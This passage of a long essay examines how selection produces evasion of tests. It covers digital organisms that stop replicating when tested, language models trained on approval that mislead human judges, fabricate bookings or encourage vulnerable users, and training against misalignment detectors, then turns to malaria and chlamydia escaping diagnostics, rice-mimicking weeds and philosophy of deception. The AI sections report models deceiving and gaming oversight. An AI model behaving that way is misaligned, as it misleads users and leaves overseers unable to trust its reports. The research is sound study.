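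Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that he had been giving the organisms the same input numbers in every test, and they had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They seemed not to reproduce in the test, but back in the population they reproduced faster than their ancestors.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution that the organisms met in ordinary life, so they could no longer use the inputs to detect the test. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time, at random. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during its test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster afterwards. Even an organism that performed them nine times in ten would pass one test in ten, and with new mutants constantly arriving,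 that could be enough to keep replication rates rising.

The approach that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and, during the run, deleted any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Presumably it worked because an organism could no longer gain anything by looking slow on a single occasion.

This story shows several of Wiener's marks. Stopping under test is secrecy, the second mark, and also a bluff, the fourth, because a fast organism passed for one that couldn't reproduce. Ofria's mistake was to keep the inputs unchanged, and the population evolved to exploit it, which is the fifth mark. When he corrected the mistake, the population's behaviour changed, which is the third mark, to a mixed strategy like occasionally bluffing with a Jack in Kuhn's poker. Once he tracked lineages, the population produced no further countermove, and the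 problem stayed solved, as the Augustinian devil's problems do.

As with Krčah's toppling creatures, nothing had to detect the change of rules. Organisms that performed the tasks at random may well have appeared earlier, but they would have had little chance of spreading until the new inputs stopped others from passing the test every time.

The story is a researcher's recollection, not a published experiment with data. Lehman and colleagues gathered such stories through mailing lists and made the contributors co-authors. They call the collection fact-checked, but say most of the stories had previously circulated only by word of mouth. The account omits how many populations Ofria ran and how many of them evolved to play dead. Discover had described the set-up thirteen years earlier, close to the time of the test, but gave his purpose only as seeing what would happen if he stopped the organisms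 from adapting. The case is good evidence that selection can produce this kind of concealment, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Training on approval

When developers train a language model on people's judgements of its answers, a mistake lowers the score only if the judge notices it. Training therefore selects against noticeable mistakes, and we might expect the remaining ones to become harder to notice.

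Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it on scores from either a reward model made for that task or a general one based on people's preferences between chatbots. In another task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two easiest tests.

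The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. They could write and run their own tests, and they didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
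|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance after training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they hadn't become lazy.

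The outputs had changed as one would expect from the filter. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but after training they could pass every one. They were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that judges looked for. On the reading task, the arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

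These numbers need a large correction. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The model in training received only its opening, about a tenth of an average passage, which was too little to determine the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not assess whether its answers were correct.

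Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages and a newer language model that reasoned in writing before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the shortened passages. However, they didn't repeat the human judgements, and they retrained only one of the three set-ups. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with roughly a third of its descriptions cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there.

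Wen's group replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They pointed out that popular training software often cuts texts short, and said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. The critics answered that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its setup as ordinary practice.

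The critics have the stronger argument about the size of the effect. A judge who can't see the passage can't tell a true answer from a false one, so every well-argued mistake is a hidden variant from the start. Giving the judge the passage makes many mistakes visible, so being right becomes a good way to win approval. The 2024 experiment is best read as a case of what approval training does when judges can check very little, and it is a poor guide to what happens when they can check a good deal.

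### Targeted harm and quiet benchmarks

The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. One of them, Micah Carroll, had studied this earlier with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The study started with a safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all of the settings tested. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it. After a few rounds of training, the model was reporting bookings that didn't exist.

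In another setting, simulated users told the model about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings for good advice, but a few approved when the model encouraged them. Even when these vulnerable users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them from what it knew about them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else proper advice. An auditor who read 20 random conversations would have about a two in three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

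Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The scores often didn't change after training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, they did not differ from the original model's. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when those examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. The overseer at the fifth test is in the same position, because the alarms have become rarer while the fault is as common as before.

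The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers gave them the weaknesses that the trained model went on to exploit, so the experiments can't establish how many real people would reward a model for such advice. They do show that a model can learn to give it when only a small minority of users reward it.

How often a model misleads people and how effectively it does so can also change independently. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a rise in frequency. Training on feedback brought the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also substantially increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured, including empty rhetoric and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements.

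*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. After researchers fine-tuned small open models on examples graded for deception, the models' lies succeeded more often, without a clear change in how often they lied when they had an incentive to. An audit that counted lies would have missed this. The researchers selected for deception on purpose and used simulated customers, so the result shows what an audit can overlook but doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces better liars. In the same experiments, training that favoured the company's interests didn't significantly increase deception, and training that favoured honesty reduced it.

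### Correcting a model or replacing it

A developer who has a test for bad behaviour can train a model against it until the model passes. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses monitors, including those that read a model's written reasoning. It lists work in which penalizing what a monitor detects made some models more honest but left others misbehaving in ways the monitor missed.

The developer can also keep the test out of training and discard the models that fail it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) compares the two approaches using invented numbers. Suppose 10% of a developer's ideas for training an AI produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims the developer wanted. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so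 do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A developer who discards each failure and tries another idea until one passes will end up with an aligned model half the time.

Now suppose the developer trains each failing model until it passes, and a small change is enough for any model to pass. All 100 models eventually pass, but only 10 are aligned. MacDermott concedes that the 10% is a guess about how training would go, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions.

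A corrected model keeps nearly everything it had when it failed, including its aims, while a fresh model inherits nothing directly from the discarded one. In practice, though, developers look at which attempts scored well and choose their next attempts accordingly, so a trait that helps models pass the test can carry over through those choices. MacDermott acknowledges this but points out that in ordinary machine learning, choosing between models by their test scores distorts the scores far less than training on the test does.

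Starting afresh also helps only if some of the ideas work. A reader of MacDermott's post objected that the ideas may well succeed or fail together, in which case trying another adds little. If only 1% of models were aligned, and aligned models were just twice as likely as the others to pass, a developer who discarded every model that failed would still have only about a 2% chance of ending up with an aligned one.

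## Pathogens and weeds that escape the tests used against them

Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass a test that one researcher ran on a computer. Doctors and farmers apply similar tests to living things on a far larger scale. Health workers treat people whose blood tests positive for malaria, and rice farmers pull up seedlings that don't look like rice. Parasites that the tests miss and weeds that resemble rice should therefore become more common, for the same reason that the hidden variants took over the filtered batch. Real cases only partly fit Wiener's remark about germs that mutate just when we think we have beaten them.

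### Why the rabbit runs faster

Biologists call a series of adaptations and counter-adaptations an *evolutionary arms race*. In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen reported from the fossil record that, within a given kind of animal or plant, groups that had lasted a long time were about as likely to die out as new ones. If species got better at surviving over time, the old groups should have been safer. Van Valen proposed that a species lives largely among other species, which adapt too, so it has to keep adapting to hold its place. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

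Richard Dawkins and John Krebs asked in 1979 which side such a race favours, and took their answer from Aesop. The rabbit runs faster than the fox because it is running for its life, while the fox is running only for its dinner. A fox that loses a chase can still raise cubs later, but a rabbit that loses never breeds again, so selection acts more strongly on the speed of rabbits.

Medical tests create a similar imbalance. A positive result can lead to treatment that ends a parasite's line in that patient, while a clinic that misses an infection keeps using the same test. The comparison is limited because clinics don't change through reproduction. They change their tests when somebody notices a problem, which can take years.

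### A malaria test and a missing gene

*Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, produces large amounts of a protein called HRP2, which circulates in the patient's blood. The usual rapid test is a strip with antibodies that bind to HRP2. A health worker can test a drop of blood from a fingertip and read the result in about twenty minutes, without a microscope.

The gene for the protein is called *pfhrp2*, and a parasite that has lost it makes no HRP2. Where health workers give malaria drugs only after a positive test, a patient whose infection the test misses goes home untreated, and mosquitoes keep picking up the parasite. The test sometimes still detects a parasite without *pfhrp2*, because a related gene, *pfhrp3*, makes a very similar protein. The test can't detect a parasite that lacks both genes.

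Eritrea introduced rapid malaria tests in its villages and small clinics in 2006. In 2014 health facilities began to report negative results for patients whose parasites were visible under a microscope. When the health ministry checked 50 such cases of falciparum malaria, the rapid tests had missed 41. The ministry ruled out bad storage, user error and faulty batches as causes.

Berhane, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum*, then examined parasites from patients at two hospitals. The parasites lacked the *pfhrp2* gene in 21 of 26 patients at Ghindae and 10 of 24 at Massawa. All 31 of these infections also lacked *pfhrp3*. The rapid test missed all 31 and detected the other 19.

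The researchers chose these hospitals partly because the region had reported so many false negatives, so the shares are weak evidence about Eritrea as a whole. But the missing genes matched the failed tests perfectly, which leaves hardly any doubt that the deletions caused the failures. Berhane and colleagues think the tests probably made these parasites common, because Eritrean health workers used the tests widely and based treatment on the results. The parasites without *pfhrp2* were also unusually alike, as we would expect if a few ancestors had recently multiplied. At a typical genetic marker, two of them differed 11% of the time, compared with 44% for parasites that had the gene. However, the researchers had no older samples, so they couldn't check whether the deletion had been rarer before the tests arrived.

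*Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (Feleke, Reichert and colleagues, 2021) reports a later and much larger survey across the border, which enrolled 12,572 people with symptoms of malaria at 108 health facilities. Each person took two rapid tests, one of which could also detect a different protein of the parasite. Of the 2,714 people who tested positive for falciparum malaria, 13.3% tested negative for HRP2 on both tests but positive for the other protein. Laboratory analysis of some of these infections found *pfhrp2* missing in 72.7%. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimate of 9.7% for the share of cases that a clinic relying on HRP2 would miss because of the deletion. The World Health Organization advises countries to change tests when this share reaches 5%. Regional estimates ranged from 1.1% in Gambella to 14.9% in Tigray.

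Feleke and colleagues also looked for signs of selection in the DNA next to the missing gene. When parasites mate inside a mosquito, their chromosomes swap pieces, so the DNA around an old mutation differs between parasites. A mutation that has spread quickly from one ancestor is still surrounded by that ancestor's DNA. The usual measure is the chance that two parasites with the mutation have identical DNA from there out to a given distance. For the missing *pfhrp2*, this chance was still about 97% at 28,000 DNA letters, but it fell quickly around intact copies of the gene and around the missing *pfhrp3*. Parasites therefore seem to have lost *pfhrp3* long ago, probably more than once, whereas the loss of *pfhrp2* spread recently from a single origin.

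### What the deletion costs

Losing the *pfhrp2* gene may do a malaria parasite some harm. Watson, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*, fitted a model of malaria transmission to Eritrean and Ethiopian surveys from different years. They estimated that a parasite without the gene contributes 96.4% as much to new infections each day as an ordinary one. Parasites without the gene should therefore slowly become rarer where nobody tests.

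Testing can easily outweigh a handicap of 3.6%. Suppose a positive test leads to treatment halfway through an infection, and treatment halves the number of new infections that the patient passes on. If tests catch 7.2% of ordinary infections, ordinary parasites lose 3.6% of their transmission on average, which cancels the handicap. If tests catch more than that, selection favours the deletion.

In the model of Watson and colleagues, selection for the deletion is strongest where malaria is fairly rare. In places with a lot of malaria, people often carry several strains at once. An ordinary strain then triggers the test, and the drugs also kill any strain with the deletion. Many infected people are also immune enough not to feel ill, so they never go to a clinic to be tested. A programme that reduces malaria weakens both effects, and the deletion then gives a parasite a greater advantage.

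Watson and colleagues report that by 2023 surveys had found deletions in 40 of 47 countries, and that three countries had switched to other tests. That count of 40 measures how widespread the deletions are, not how common, since a country with a handful of such parasites counts the same as Eritrea. Survey results can also conflict. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, a survey of people without symptoms found deletions in 6.4% of infections, but a later study with better laboratory methods found none in symptomatic patients.

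### Deletions older than the tests

If the tests made the deletion common, it should have been rarer before they came into wide use. Woldearegai, Krüger and colleagues (2025) tested this on stored blood samples in *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009*. Of 74 usable samples, 2 had parasites lacking both genes and 21 had parasites lacking only *pfhrp3*. None had parasites lacking only *pfhrp2*.

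The difference between the 2.7% of 2009 and the 9.7% of the later survey may not reflect growth. With only two cases in 74, the true share in 2009 could have been anywhere from below 1% to about 9%. The old samples also came from the southwest and east of Ethiopia, while most of the later ones came from the north.

The old samples are consistent with selection by the tests, since selection acts on variation that already exists. But they count against Wiener's order of events, in which the mutation appears just when medicine is winning. Some parasites already lacked the genes before testing became widespread, and the tests then made that lack an advantage.

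The 21 samples without *pfhrp3* help to explain why the advantage was so large. In the later Ethiopian survey, 12 of 26 infections that had lost only *pfhrp2* still tested positive, presumably because of the similar protein from *pfhrp3*. If a parasite has already lost *pfhrp3*, losing *pfhrp2* leaves neither protein for the test to detect. So in 2009 more than a quarter of the sampled infections were one deletion away from escaping the test. A parasite that lacks only *pfhrp3* still makes HRP2 and should test positive, so chance or something other than these tests must have made that first deletion common, even though it can look like preparation for the second.

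Peru is a harder case because health workers there mostly diagnosed malaria with microscopes, even though scientists first found the deletions in Peruvian patients. Gyuricza, Fola and colleagues (2026), in *Malaria control and the unexpected spread of diagnostic-resistant Plasmodium falciparum in Peru*, studied samples from earlier projects in the Amazonian region of Loreto. The share of parasites lacking both genes rose from 18% (13 of 71) in 2003 to 87% (33 of 38) in 2018. Maynas, the province that supplied nearly all the samples, reported using only 26,855 rapid tests, mostly in isolated communities, during a major campaign against malaria from 2005 to 2010. Peru stopped using HRP2 tests after 2010, but the deletions kept spreading.

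In Gyuricza and colleagues' explanation, the campaign reduced malaria so much that only a few lineages of parasites survived. After such a *bottleneck*, whatever the survivors carry becomes common, whether or not it is useful. After 2010, a single lineage made up 88% of the parasites that lacked both genes.

To test whether luck was enough, the researchers simulated the parasite population over 15 years, or 135 generations. They counted a simulation as reaching *fixation* if more than 75% of parasites ended up missing both genes. When the deletions gave no advantage, at most about one simulation in ten reached fixation. For fixation to occur consistently, each deletion had to increase reproduction by at least 3% per generation. Over 135 generations, a 3% advantage compounds to a factor of about 54. That could turn a ratio of 18 parasites with both deletions to 82 rivals into nearly 12 to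 1, even if every rival already had one of the deletions.

In a second, more detailed model, the campaign made the odds of fixation by luck 17 times as high in a district of 150,000 people, but fixation still occurred in only about 6% of simulations. Gyuricza and colleagues conclude that the deletions probably also carried some advantage unrelated to the tests.

Nobody knows what that advantage is. Each deletion removes several neighbouring genes, and losing one of those might help the parasite. The advantage could also come from a gene elsewhere in the genome, such as one for drug resistance. Peruvian parasites seldom mix their DNA, so a lineage that spreads for one reason carries its other traits with it.

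An advantage for the *pfhrp2* deletion in Peru seems to conflict with the handicap that Watson and colleagues estimated for the Horn of Africa. Both could be right, because the deletion has different boundaries in Peru and Ethiopia and may affect different neighbouring genes. But if an unknown advantage can spread the deletion in Peru, a similar one might have helped it spread in Ethiopia.

### Selection or luck

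Selection and a bottleneck are difficult to tell apart afterwards, because both can leave a population with few lineages and long stretches of identical DNA. But a bottleneck reduces variety throughout the genome, while selection for one mutation reduces it mostly around that mutation if the parasites mix their DNA fairly often. In Peru, variety fell on every chromosome. In Ethiopia, the DNA was uniform around the *pfhrp2* deletion but varied around the *pfhrp3* deletion, which is on another chromosome.

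This is good evidence that luck alone didn't spread the *pfhrp2* deletion in Ethiopia, but weaker evidence about what did. Feleke and colleagues mention that parasites without these genes might cause milder illness, making people less likely to seek treatment, or might pass more easily to or from mosquitoes. The tests are still the best explanation, since they were widely used and their effect easily outweighs the estimated handicap. But this argument relies on knowing how people used the tests, because we can't tell from DNA what removed the competing parasites.

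A germ can also escape a test that had no part in selecting it. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* (Steensels, Vankeerberghen and De Beenhouwer, 2013) describes several cases at a hospital laboratory in Aalst, Belgium. In the winter of 2012–13, only 31% of the laboratory's positive influenza samples were influenza A and the rest were influenza B, although influenza A was more common nationally. A single-letter mutation in the virus's genes had stopped the laboratory's own test from working properly on one kind of influenza A. Influenza spreads among millions of people, so one hospital's test could hardly have affected which strains did well. To the laboratory, though, the problem would have looked much like Eritrea's, because in both cases a test stopped working when the germ changed.

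### The chlamydia variant that Swedish tests missed

To separate these explanations, we would like to compare similar places that use different tests for the same germ. Sweden provided such a comparison by accident.

*Chlamydia trachomatis* is a bacterium that causes a common sexually transmitted infection. Laboratories detect it by copying a chosen stretch of its DNA until there is enough to measure. Several tests used a stretch from the plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the main chromosome, because each bacterium has several copies of the ring. Steensels and colleagues recount that recorded cases in Halland County fell unexpectedly by 25% in 2006. Two scientists retested samples with a method that targets a gene on the main chromosome, and 13% of the samples were positive only on this test. The missed bacteria lacked 377 letters of the plasmid's DNA, and the tests sold by Abbott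 and Roche both targeted DNA inside the missing stretch.

A third test, from Becton Dickinson, targeted a different part of the plasmid and still worked. In *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008) compared counties that had used the different tests.

| | Counties using Abbott or Roche | Counties using Becton Dickinson |
|---|---|---|
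| Tests that were positive, first half of 2004 | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| First half of 2005 | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| First half of 2006 | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| Variant's share of infections, late 2006 to early 2007 | 20–64% | 7–19% |

The last row covers eight counties that used Abbott or Roche tests and four that used Becton Dickinson tests. The variant was more common in each of the eight than in any of the four. If the choice of test made no difference and the counties were independent, a split this complete would occur by chance once in 495 times. The counties weren't fully independent, since infections spread between neighbours. However, positive rates also fell only where laboratories used the tests that missed the variant.

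The recorded figures improved while the infection spread. By one estimate, laboratories missed about 8,000 cases in 2006. *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis*, a study at a Stockholm clinic, reports 32,555 recorded cases in Sweden in 2006 and 47,099 in 2007, after laboratories had changed their methods. Much of the increase was a backlog of infections that earlier tests had missed.

Herrmann and colleagues thought the tests might not fully explain the variant's spread. Its share reached 64% in Dalarna County and 78% in parts of the county, so it might have arrived there earlier than elsewhere or spread better for some biological reason. If the variant had a large advantage apart from escaping the tests, it should have kept spreading after laboratories changed them.

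It declined instead. Steensels and colleagues note that both companies brought out new tests in 2008 that looked for a second stretch of DNA as well as the original one. *Decline of the new Swedish variant of Chlamydia trachomatis* (Persson, Hammas and colleagues, 2012) followed the variant at one large laboratory from 2007 to 2011 and reported that it declined once suitable testing was in place. In two counties that had used Roche's test, the variant's share fell from 56% in 2007 to 6.5% in 2015, and in two that had used Becton Dickinson's, it fell from 19% to 5.2%.

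Travel between counties tends to even out these shares, but it shouldn't push them all below 7%, the lowest share Herrmann and colleagues found anywhere. The variant may have had a small handicap that mattered only once the tests could detect it. People may also have kept bringing in ordinary chlamydia from abroad, where the variant was rare. Either way, the variant stopped succeeding once the faulty tests were no longer used, so Sweden offers stronger evidence than Ethiopia that a test selected for the germs it missed.

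Another variant came to light in Finland in 2019. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* (Rantakokko-Jalava, Hokynar and colleagues, 2019) reports that laboratory staff in Turku noticed a patient whose urine was positive on one test while a swab from the same day was negative on another. Finnish laboratories found more than 160 such cases within about three months. The bacteria sequenced from ten of them all had the same single-letter change in the genetic sequence that the failing test targeted.

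Rantakokko-Jalava and colleagues hadn't yet confirmed that the change caused the test to fail, and they thought that strains with it might have been present in low numbers for a long time. They also had no comparison between places using different tests, like the one from Sweden. The Finnish variant may have been spreading because the test missed it, or it may have been an accident like the Belgian influenza.

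### Weeds that look like rice

The malaria parasites and the Swedish chlamydia escaped detection by losing DNA, which can happen in a single accident, but resembling another species takes more than that. In the 1930s the Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that weeds come to look like crops through adaptive evolution, and biologists now call this *Vavilovian mimicry*.

Barnyard grass, one of the worst weeds in rice fields, is the best-studied case. According to Zhejiang University, the kind that grows among rice has upright shoots, straight stem joints, a green stem base and compact leaves, much like rice. The likeness is closest in seedlings, which makes the weed harder to recognize during hand weeding, according to Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2017) in *Echinochloa crus-galli genome analysis provides insight into its adaptation and invasiveness*. A farmer who pulls up everything that looks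 wrong leaves behind the barnyard grass that looks most like rice, and those plants produce the next year's seed. Over many generations, farmers may have bred barnyard grass to look more like rice without wanting to.

To test this, researchers in China and the United States compared barnyard grass that resembles rice with barnyard grass that doesn't. One of them writes in *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* that the team grew more than 800 samples in an experimental paddy in 2017, planting each three times, and repeated the work with about 250 the next year. They also sequenced the genomes of 328 plants. According to Washington University's account, *Hiding in plain sight*, the weed spread from the Yangtze River region about 1,000 years ago, helped by practices that included continuous hand weeding.

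The DNA regions that showed signs of selection contained 87 genes that probably affect a plant's shape. One of them, *LAZY1*, controls how far the shoots lean outwards. The rice-like plants had also been through a population bottleneck, so some of their uniformity is probably due to chance, as in Peru. But chance is a poor explanation for their resemblance to rice in four visible traits. A weed can also get some of its resemblance by crossing with the crop. In Japan, some weedy rice has become shorter, and so more like cultivated rice, in this way.

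The more serious alternative is that rice fields favour upright plants for some other reason, such as competition for light among crowded seedlings, which might push rice and weeds toward the same shape even if nobody weeded. The signs of selection in the genome can't exclude this, because they would look the same whether weeding or shade caused them. The close resemblance between rice and weed seedlings supports hand weeding as the explanation, because farmers choose which plants to pull up at that stage.

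Herbicides could provide a test like the one in Sweden, because their effect doesn't depend on what a plant looks like. Guo and colleagues note that barnyard grass has more recently become resistant to herbicides, which protects it whether or not it looks like rice. If hand weeding maintained the resemblance, the resemblance should begin to fade in fields where farmers have switched to spraying, especially if growing like rice hinders the weed. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* lists as open questions whether the weed may lose the resemblance and whether the resemblance hinders it.

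## Whether deception requires an intention

When a farmer mistakes a barnyard grass seedling for rice and leaves it standing, the weed survives to set seed. Many people would say the weed deceived him, although nobody thinks it meant to. Philosophers disagree about whether this is real deception or only a manner of speaking. Two of the Manichaean devil's five marks, secrecy and bluffing, are ways of deceiving, so a selection process can show them in full only if deception doesn't require an intention.

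### Deceiving on purpose

Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The attempt has to succeed, so telling a lie that nobody believes is not deception. Deception doesn't have to involve words. In an example from Kant, someone packs a bag as though leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief.

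Philosophers have adjusted nearly every other part of this definition, but the versions described here all keep the word "intentionally". Some also count it as deception to keep a person in a false belief that he would otherwise have given up. Some require the deceiver to use evidence. Under those versions, making someone believe in English vampires by operating on his brain isn't deception, but convincing him by writing a bogus book is. Some count hiding a truth as deception, while others call that keeping a person in the dark.

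The reason for keeping the intention requirement is that it excludes accidents and mistakes. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, explains the difference with an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A man who shoots his neighbour's donkey because he thinks it is his own has made a mistake. If he aims at his own donkey but it moves as he fires and he hits the neighbour's, that is an accident. Similarly, someone who sincerely tells you that Sydney is the capital of Australia misleads you by mistake, and someone who trips and sends you a sad face instead of a smiling one misleads you by accident. Neither person deceives you, so a definition that drops intention needs another way to exclude such cases.

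### Deceiving by function

Biologists want a definition that works for animals whose minds they can't examine. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, say that deception occurs when three things are true:

1. One animal, the receiver, picks up *Y* (a call, for instance) from another, the signaler.
2. The receiver's response benefits the signaler, and it would be the right response if *Y* meant *X*.
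3. *X* is false on this occasion.

"Benefit" here means that the signaler's genes become more common in later generations. This requirement replaces intention as the way to tell deception from error. A bird that gives an alarm call by mistake and gains nothing when the others flee hasn't deceived them. Searcy and Nowicki consider mental states largely irrelevant to their subject, since a false alarm should do the same good and harm whether or not the caller can form an intention.

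The philosopher Brian Skyrms put a similar idea in terms of probability. The information that a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q* is

*I*(*m*, *q*) = log₂ [P(*q* given *m*) ÷ P(*q*)],

which is positive if the signal makes *q* more likely and negative if it makes *q* less likely. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if senders use it systematically and it benefits them at the receiver's expense, compared with what would happen if the receiver knew the truth and acted on it.

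Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, object to defining deception by who gains, because white lies can help the listener and some leave the liar worse off. They define it by function instead. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists, so the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise. Something is deceptive if it causes misinformation or keeps a receiver from learning something, and doing so is its function. That function can come from a person's intention or from natural selection.

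### The firefly that imitates a mate

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the *Photinus* males that come to them. This isn't deception on the traditional definition, because a firefly almost certainly has no intentions about what anyone believes. It does fit Searcy and Nowicki's definition, because the male registers the flash and responds in a way that would be right if the flash came from a mate, and his response benefits the *Photuris* female by giving her a meal.

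Applying Skyrms's definition requires probabilities. Suppose a given spot has a 10% chance of holding a *Photinus* female, a 5% chance of holding a *Photuris* hunter and an 85% chance of holding neither. Every *Photinus* female flashes, but the number of hunters that copy the flash can vary.

| | Before a flash | After a flash, if 1 hunter in 50 imitates it | After a flash, if every hunter does |
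|---|---|---|---|
| *Photinus* female | 10% | 99% | 67% |
| *Photuris* hunter | 5% | 1% | 33% |
| Neither | 85% | 0% | 0% |

A hunter's flash raises the probability that a mate is waiting, which is false, in both of the last two columns. A male who knew the truth would stay away, so the hunter gains at his expense. Skyrms therefore counts the flash as deception whether the trick is rare or universal.

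Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, argue that this definition covers too much. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and shows you that the third is empty. The chance for each of the other cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so by Skyrms's standard you have received misinformation, even though you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis say that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

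They also find Skyrms's test of benefit too easy to pass. In one of their examples, a misleading signal earns the sender 4 points, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth. But the sender's signals in that situation earn 4.5 points on average, so selection would make the misleading one rarer. It could have appeared merely by accident, which the test was supposed to exclude.

Skyrms used his definition of deception to argue, against Kant, that universal deception is possible. Fallis replied in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) that the signals Skyrms calls deceptive only leave receivers less well informed than they could have been.

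Fallis and Lewis accept an awkward result of the stricter standard, that the firefly's trick is sneaky but not deceptive once it is established. When few hunters use the trick, a hunter's flash misleads because it lowers the probability that a hunter is there, from 5% to 1% in the table. When every hunter uses it, the flash raises that probability to 33% and only rules out an empty spot. If we measure accuracy by the probability of the true state, the flash in my table's meadow stops being deceptive once slightly more than a tenth of the hunters use the trick, even though they still eat males.

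Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, propose a solution in which deception works by partly copying a model, here the *Photinus* flash. Its function is to produce the same representation that the model would produce, but a false one. The male represents a mate when there is none. On this account the flash is deceptive, as it intuitively seems to be, but only if his inner state means "mate" and not "mate or hunter", and the theory of what such states mean is disputed. The account also implies that bacteria can't be deceived unless they represent something.

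Fallis and Lewis are right about the cups, but it is hard to believe that a trick stops being a trick when it becomes common. Still, all these writers agree that deception needs no intention. They distinguish deception from error by asking whether something explains why the misleading signal keeps appearing.

The bluffs that regret matching produces in Kuhn's game meet even the strict test. When Ben holds the Queen, Ann is equally likely to have the Jack or the King, and her bet lowers the probability that she has the Jack from 1/2 to 1/4. A bluff therefore moves Ben's belief away from the truth, and this effect is not accidental, because bluffing can be part of Ann's equilibrium strategy.

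Malaria parasites that lack the protein the rapid test detects are a less clear case. Searcy and Nowicki would probably not count them as deceptive, since a missing protein is hardly a signal and they doubt that withholding information is deceptive. If we define deception by function, the answer depends on why the gene deletion spread. In Ethiopia, it probably spread because it helped parasites escape the test, so a health worker who wrongly concludes that a patient is free of malaria has been deceived. In Peru, something else seems to have spread the deletion, so the same wrong conclusion would just be an error.

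Training can give a behavior a function too, since Krstić uses a theory on which functions can come from natural selection "or some comparable selection process". The language model that learned to report bookings that didn't exist was rewarded because its users believed the reports, so the reports' function was plausibly to mislead them. To meet the traditional definition of deception, the model must also have believed the booking had failed and chosen its words to hide this.

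### Reasons that nobody has

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a *free-floating rationale* lets us say what a false report or a firefly's flash is *for* even if nobody designed it. A free-floating rationale is a reason that explains why something exists, although nobody had that reason in mind. For example, soon after a cuckoo chick hatches in another bird's nest, it pushes the other eggs out. The reason is that it will then get all the food its foster parents bring. Neither the chick nor its mother knew this, and probably nobody did until a naturalist watched the nest.

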